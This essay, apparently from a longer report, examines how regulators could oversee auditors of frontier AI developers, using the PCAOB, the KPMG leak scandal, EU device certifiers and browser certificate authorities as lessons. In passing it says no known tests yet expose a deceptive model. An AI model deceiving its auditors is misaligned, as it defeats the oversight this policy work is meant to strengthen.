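Governments could reward developers for good audits as well as penalise them for bad ones. One possible reward is a "safe harbour", which protects a company from some legal claims if it meets stated conditions. New York's employers had no such protection. Wright and colleagues point out that federal officials never promised to spare an employer that published a bias audit, so an employer could create evidence against itself by obeying the city's law.

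Other states have offered companies some protection. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies that follow a recognised security standard a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches. Connecticut's new law, SB5, which takes effect in October 2027, gives employers weaker protection over hiring tools. Courts and the state's human rights commission may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when somebody claims discrimination, but blaming the software is no defence, as Cunningham and Witt explain. Judges can give a thorough test more weight than a careless one, although Edelman's study of grievance procedures suggests they may not look closely at the testing.

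As originally written, SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers a defence when someone sued them for injury or damage. Supporters of this approach argue that developers would accept strict standards in return for protection, and that courts are poorly equipped to judge AI safety. The protection would also encourage smaller developers to seek an audit even if no law required one.

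A safe harbour for developers that pass an audit may lead them to ignore anything the auditor doesn't test. Suppose a developer's model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of damage, which the developer would have to pay for. A $3 million repair that halved the chance would save $5 million in expected damages, so it would be worth buying. But if passing the audit blocks all claims, the repair saves the developer nothing. The developer will then pay for it only if the auditor insists, and today's auditors would miss many such faults. A safe harbour also makes a favourable report far more valuable, so developers would have more reason to shop around for one.

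A better safe harbour would reward companies for fixing the problems an audit finds. The US Environmental Protection Agency has used one since the 1990s. Its audit policy waives the punitive part of a fine if a company discovers a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60. The company must still give up any significant profit it made from the violation, and injured neighbours can still sue. Repeated violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify.

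Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that companies that reported their own violations and promised to police themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. These companies may have been more careful to begin with, as may doctors who choose to recertify. The agency's policy also covers only violations that companies find voluntarily, so it would have to be adapted for audits required by law.

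Illinois could, for instance, waive most of a fine if a developer fixes a serious problem found in an audit within 60 days and the auditor confirms the fix, and double the fine if the developer misses the deadline. The maximum fine for a first violation is now $1 million, so a developer that waited would risk $2 million. That is still little money for a company with $500 million in revenue, so the state might also need the power to suspend use of the model until the problem is fixed. New York City would need a different approach, because employers there feared discrimination suits much more than fines. The city can't change federal law, but Congress could stop courts from treating a published bias audit as evidence against an employer that promptly fixed or withdrew its tool. Rejected applicants could still sue using the employer's underlying hiring records, but they would lose the use of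 a ready-made report, which few of them can find now.

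## Who checks the auditors

A regulator who uses an audit to decide whether to fine a developer is relying on the auditor to have done the work properly. An overseer can check the auditor's work in three ways.

Accreditation comes first, before the audit starts. The accreditor looks at an auditor's staff, methods and conflicts of interest, and can turn away a firm that offers to test biological risks without employing a biologist. But the accreditor can't know whether the biologist will later run the promised tests. An inspector who reads the file of a finished audit can discover a skipped test or a conclusion based on thin evidence, though a careful forger may produce a convincing file. To catch the forger, somebody has to repeat some of the measurements, as the back-checks did in Gujarat. Repeating them won't help if the auditor chose a useless test.

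Repeating a small share of an auditor's tests can still deter fraud. Suppose an auditor invents 10 of the 200 test results in a report. An overseer who repeats 20 of the tests at random has a 66 per cent chance of picking at least one with an invented result. In the earlier example, where honesty cost the auditor $4 million, a 5 per cent chance of exposure was enough to deter fraud only if the auditor stood to lose $80 million. At 66 per cent, a loss of about $6 million is enough.

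### Inspecting financial auditors

American accounting firms used to check one another through "peer review". *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) reports that these reviews took place every three years, looked mainly at firm-wide matters such as staff management, and rarely led to punishment. After Enron collapsed, Congress replaced peer review of listed companies' auditors with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is a non-profit body, funded largely by a compulsory fee on listed companies and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

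The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It picks most audits because they look risky and a few at random (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). It tells the firm which audits it has picked only shortly beforehand, so that the firm can't tidy up the files. If the inspectors find a serious gap and the firm can't explain it, they record a "Part I.A deficiency", which means the auditor didn't have enough evidence for its opinion, though the client's accounts may still be correct.

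The public report gives the number of deficient audits without naming the clients. Criticisms of a firm's wider quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months, which gives it a good reason to fix them quickly.

One finding can improve many audits. In the 2004 inspections, the PCAOB found that five of Deloitte's clients had misclassified some of their debts. Deloitte searched its other audits and found the same error in three more. The PCAOB also alerted other firms, and more companies corrected their accounts. An overseer of AI auditors could alert other auditors in the same way after finding, for example, that one of them had left a test environment connected to the internet.

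### Whether the inspections worked

Every auditor of American listed companies faces inspection, so researchers have looked abroad for comparison groups. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of whom the PCAOB could not inspect because their governments barred it. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also manipulated profits less. The two groups of auditors had not differed noticeably before inspections began, which makes it less likely that other differences between the countries explain the results, though some of those differences may have mattered only later.

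The benefits also spread to audits that inspectors could not select. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but shared an auditor with companies that were. Audits of the companies without a US listing improved after the auditor's first inspection.

Gipper and colleagues asked whether investors trusted audited accounts more. They measured how strongly a share price reacts to a surprise in a company's profits:

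price change = response coefficient × earnings surprise

The coefficient is smaller when investors doubt the figures, because an earnings surprise then moves the share price less. Inspections reached different auditors at different times, so the researchers could compare companies whose auditors had been inspected with those whose auditors had not. The coefficient rose significantly after inspection, mainly for companies that reported profits. It also rose among clients of small auditors, whose first inspections the PCAOB spread over three years. Investors may still trust accounts that don't deserve it, and the paper does not claim that the benefits of inspection exceeded the costs. Two of its three authors also held research or advisory posts at the PCAOB.

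The clearest numbers come from *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015). From 2010 the PCAOB told inspectors to look harder at how auditors examined their clients' internal controls. DeFond and Lennox measured the share of each firm's inspected audits that inspectors criticised on this point. They estimated that a firm at the 10th percentile of criticism had a 2.0 per cent chance of later giving a client an adverse opinion on its controls, compared with 5.2 per cent for a firm at the 90th percentile.

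The increase in adverse opinions seems to reflect better auditing rather than firms becoming harsher to please the inspectors. The criticised firms gave more adverse opinions to clients whose accounts were in fact wrong at the time, and the large firms also raised their fees, as we would expect if they were doing more work. Giving more adverse opinions would not have satisfied the inspectors, because they had never criticised a firm for giving too few, only for weak testing or weak evaluation of what the tests found.

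In the published version of *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), however, DeFond and Lennox cite interviews in which auditors described most inspection deficiencies as differences of professional judgement. DeFond and Lennox also acknowledge that earlier research had generally found little evidence that inspections improved audits in the United States.

The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the accounting firms, makes a similar point using figures published by NACD, an association of company directors. Between 2009 and 2022, PCAOB inspectors found 1,451 of 4,668 audits by the largest firms deficient, about 31 per cent. Only 37 of all these audits led to a major correction of the client's accounts, so at least 97 per cent of the deficient audits led to no such correction. The accounting firms have an interest in this argument, and some errors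 probably remain undiscovered. But a PCAOB inspection is largely a process audit, since it checks whether the auditor collected enough evidence.

On balance, the inspections seem to have made auditors more careful. But accountants already knew how to test a company's controls, and the inspectors mostly had to make them do it. An inspector of AI auditors could achieve less, because nobody yet knows which tests would expose a deceptive model.

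### KPMG's stolen lists

An overseer learns little about an auditor's ordinary work from an inspection if the auditor knows in advance which audit will be inspected. In 2014 KPMG received about twice as many criticisms from the PCAOB as its competitors. It then began hiring PCAOB staff, according to *Former KPMG Executive And Former PCAOB Employee Convicted Of Wire Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). One of them, Brian Sweet, brought the confidential list of audits chosen for inspection in 2015. Jeffrey Wada, an inspections leader still at the PCAOB, passed on the lists for 2016 and 2017. He was looking for a job at KPMG when he left a voicemail calling one of them the "grocery list".

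Senior KPMG partners had colleagues secretly re-review the audits chosen for inspection and strengthen the files, and gave the partners in charge of those audits a false explanation. The scheme ended in 2017 when a partner learned that her audit was on the list and reported it.

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). In 2022 an appeals court ruled in another case that confidential regulatory information is not "property" under the federal fraud law. After that ruling, prosecutors dropped the charges against Wada and a KPMG executive whom a jury had convicted, and a judge threw out the convictions of four people who had pleaded guilty, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). A law on AI audits should therefore specifically forbid leaking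 or using an inspector's plans. It should also make inspectors wait before joining a firm they have inspected.

Accounting firms' internal checks have a similar weakness even without theft. Aobdia and Petacchi found in *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?* that partners could predict which of their audits the firm would check, and that their teams concentrated effort on those audits. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, an AI overseer would probably inspect every audit, and auditors would know this. The overseer could still keep secret which tests it would repeat and which staff it would interview.

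### When the overseer changes

In August 2026 the PCAOB published unusually good results for the largest firms. Ho and Flook give the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency in each year's inspections:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

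The Big Four's combined rate fell from 20 to 8 per cent in a single year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the probability that chance explains this at 1 in 14,000. Either the firms improved a great deal or the inspections became easier.

There are reasons to distrust the inspections. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2025 that would have abolished the PCAOB, though the Senate took that part out. The SEC then removed four of the five board members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. It also approved a budget of $362.1 million (Thomson Reuters, *SEC approves PCAOB's 2026 budget with major cuts to spending*, 2026), 9.4 per cent lower than the year before. The new chair and his chief of staff had both worked at EY, whose rate fell the most among the Big Four.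 The previous year, all the Big Four reports carried the same date, but this time the dates were up to nine weeks apart. The blog suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings, but describes this as speculation about a confidential process.

There is also fairly good evidence that audits really improved. Deficiency rates were already falling before the new chair arrived in February 2026, and the two smaller firms improved as well. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff (Accounting Today, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, 2026). In October, PCAOB staff reported continued improvement across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, 2026). But a survey of audit regulators around the world found slightly more faulty audits in 2025 than in 2024 (Accounting Today, *IFIAR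 sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*).

The Big Four's rate had been only 12 per cent in 2020 and more than doubled by 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. The quality of auditing seems unlikely to have swung that far in both directions, so the inspectors' strictness probably changed too. An AI overseer could measure its own strictness by slipping a few old audit files, with names and dates removed, into each year's inspections. If inspectors passed files that their predecessors had failed, the standard would have loosened.

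Most of the PCAOB's other recent decisions point towards lighter oversight. It brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026). In June 2026 it proposed to stop requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The new board also plans to inspect firms' overall systems of quality control instead of looking for faults in particular audits. Such reviews can reveal problems that a few files don't show, but the peer reviews that Congress replaced also focused mainly on firms' systems. However, the PCAOB set up five specialist enforcement units in November (Prickett, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*,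 2026).

### The breast implants that passed

The EU tightened its oversight of medical device certifiers after a scandal and then had too few certifiers. To sell a higher-risk medical device in the EU, a manufacturer must get a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private company that a national government has authorised. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which can be in another member state.

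TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that certified the French implant maker PIP, visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before each visit. A German patient later argued in court that the invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. French officials discovered it in March 2010, after surgeons noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had received them.

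TÜV was an authorised certifier throughout, so approving it at the outset did not expose the problem. The courts took over a decade to decide whether it was to blame. A French commercial court held it liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in 2015. France's highest court reopened the case in 2018, which led to the Paris ruling against TÜV in 2021.

Other certifiers were no stricter. In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with the same flaws as a recalled one and found a notified body willing to approve the design. What was in effect a planted fault revealed more about the certifier than its paperwork would have.

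From 2013 the EU sent joint teams from the Commission and several countries to examine the notified bodies, whose number fell from about 80 to fewer than 60 within a few years. A 2017 regulation made all of them reapply under stricter rules. It also required them to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of its products, which addresses the two main failings in the PIP case.

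The new system couldn't cope with the work. By October 2022 only 36 notified bodies had approval. Manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates, which typically took 13 to 18 months each. They complained of much higher fees, and some stopped selling specialised products, including devices for children with heart defects. In 2023 the EU extended its deadlines. Some high-risk devices can now stay on sale under certificates from the old system until the end of 2027, more than 17 years after officials discovered the fraud. In December 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen the rules, partly by ending the five-year limit on certificates.

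Stricter oversight may still have improved the remaining certifiers, and some of those that left probably should have. The mistake was requiring everyone to get new certificates before enough certifiers were approved to issue them. The same could happen under the EU's AI Act, which also relies on notified bodies, and some medical devices that contain AI will join the same queue.

### When readers can reject the auditor

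Customers often ask a software company for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate as evidence of good security. Oversight of the accounting firms that write SOC 2 reports is fairly weak. They undergo peer review every three years and normally choose their own reviewers. Congress abandoned much the same arrangement for auditors of listed companies after Enron.

Website security has a better system. When a browser shows that a connection is secure, it relies on a certificate from an authority that must pass regular outside audits. In 2016 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that a Chinese authority called WoSign had backdated certificates to get round a ban on an obsolete encryption method and had concealed its purchase of another authority. Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from both and announced that it would no longer accept audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office,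 which had audited WoSign.

Mozilla, which was neither the auditor's client nor its regulator, had technical staff and could make an audit worthless by refusing to accept it. A certificate authority has no reason to hire a lenient auditor whose reports browser makers reject. Browser makers now also expect authorities to record new certificates in public logs, where anyone can look for any that shouldn't have been issued.

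AI developers can't put their most sensitive records in a public log. But a law could let officials in Illinois reject future reports from an auditor whose work had proved unreliable. Large customers could exclude such auditors without a new law by naming in their contracts the auditors whose reports they will accept.

### Three proposals for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit that could pay staff more than the government does, and a government would have to approve its standards. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. It might also have a second auditor redo an audit with the same access. Until such a body exists, they want developers, insurers and philanthropists to fund public reports on audit quality, including how often two auditors reach the same conclusion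 from the same evidence.

The proposal also includes safeguards against capture of the overseer. The overseer would have several sources of funding and a board with many members from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint and remove board members. The PCAOB's recent history shows why capture by a single government is a concern.

In the United States this protection may be hard to provide. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the rule letting the SEC remove PCAOB members only for good cause, because it put them too far outside the president's control. An American body with power to punish auditors would probably have to accept similar presidential control, and letting foreign governments choose its members would be harder still. Congress could at least fund it by a fixed levy, so that officials couldn't cut its funding through the yearly budget.

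A second approach, already available, is to accredit the auditors. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. A national accreditation body checks a certifier's competence and impartiality and watches some of its auditors at work. This could exclude firms that sell certificates without doing the audits. But ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers how a company manages AI, so a certifier could meet every requirement without being able to test a frontier model.

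Independent verification organisations (IVOs) under the federal FRONTIER Act would have a strong reason to look for faults, because they could lose their licences if a model they had verified fell short. But officials would usually learn of a failure only after an incident, so they would also need to inspect the IVOs' work and repeat some of their tests.

Illinois has none of these arrangements, and its officials may never see the full audit report, let alone the auditor's working papers. Giving officials access to both would be an easy first step, because they can't check evidence that only the auditor and the developer have seen.

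### Another layer to capture

Critics can reasonably object that the industry could capture an overseer too. Suppose auditors wrongly pass 20 of every 100 failing systems. An independent overseer that catches half of these mistakes leaves 10. If the overseer protects the auditors instead, all 20 remain, and the public pays for both the audits and the oversight and may trust the results more than before.

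Whoever checks the auditors has to have different interests from them. Peer reviewers were accountants who could expect other accountants to review them in turn, while the PCAOB's inspectors are its own employees. Lamoreaux found that PCAOB inspections were associated with better audits even in countries that already had a local audit regulator, so an extra layer of oversight can help.

Not every overseer needs its own overseer, if outsiders can see enough to notice when something is wrong. The law requires the PCAOB to publish its inspection results, so critics could spot the sudden fall to 8 per cent, but they couldn't explain it because the reasons are secret.

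Government testers need outside scrutiny too. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US government's official tests of facial recognition failed for years to measure differences between racial groups. Independent researchers drew attention to the problem. When the government measured the differences in 2019, it found some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

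An AI overseer should therefore publish how many of each auditor's results it rechecked, how many didn't match, and how many of the planted faults the auditor found. These figures wouldn't reveal a developer's secrets, and an auditor that found only three of ten planted faults would have trouble defending its work.

### Strict oversight with few auditors

The PCAOB had more than 500 inspectors in late 2025, according to a board member's statement on its budget. Specialist organisations probably have fewer people than that working full-time on evaluating frontier AI safety. An AI audit overseer of that size would take people who are needed to do the audits.

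An overseer of AI audits wouldn't need to be nearly as large as the PCAOB, whose inspectors review more than 900 audits a year, or nearly two each. At that rate, three or four people could inspect the audits of six frontier developers. AI audits are less standardised and the overseer would have to repeat some tests, so 20 people might be more realistic. That is still only about as many as Apollo Research employs, and the overseer could borrow some of its staff from government institutes.

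A small market also makes the harshest penalty hard to use. When KPMG admitted selling illegal tax shelters in 2005, prosecutors settled for $456 million and a promise of reform instead of taking the firm to trial. Many observers thought prosecutors feared destroying one of only four big accounting firms, three years after the fall of Arthur Andersen. If only one firm can test biological risks well, an AI regulator will hesitate to ban it, and the firm will know this. The regulator needs smaller penalties that it would be willing to use, such as fines, a year without new clients, or repeating half of the firm's tests at the firm's expense.

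Strict rules can also drive out bad auditors. In earlier work, DeFond and Lennox found that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act improved audits by causing small, low-quality firms to leave the market. Thousands of other accountants could take over those firms' clients. In AI, however, losing a single specialist team could leave a whole category of risk untested.

Regulators could reduce this danger by approving new auditors provisionally, repeating more of their tests at first, and granting full approval to those whose results hold up. Before setting a deadline, regulators should work out how many audits the approved firms can do well in a year. If eight developers need an audit and the firms can manage five, fully auditing the five riskiest and doing narrower audits of the rest would be better than rushing all eight.
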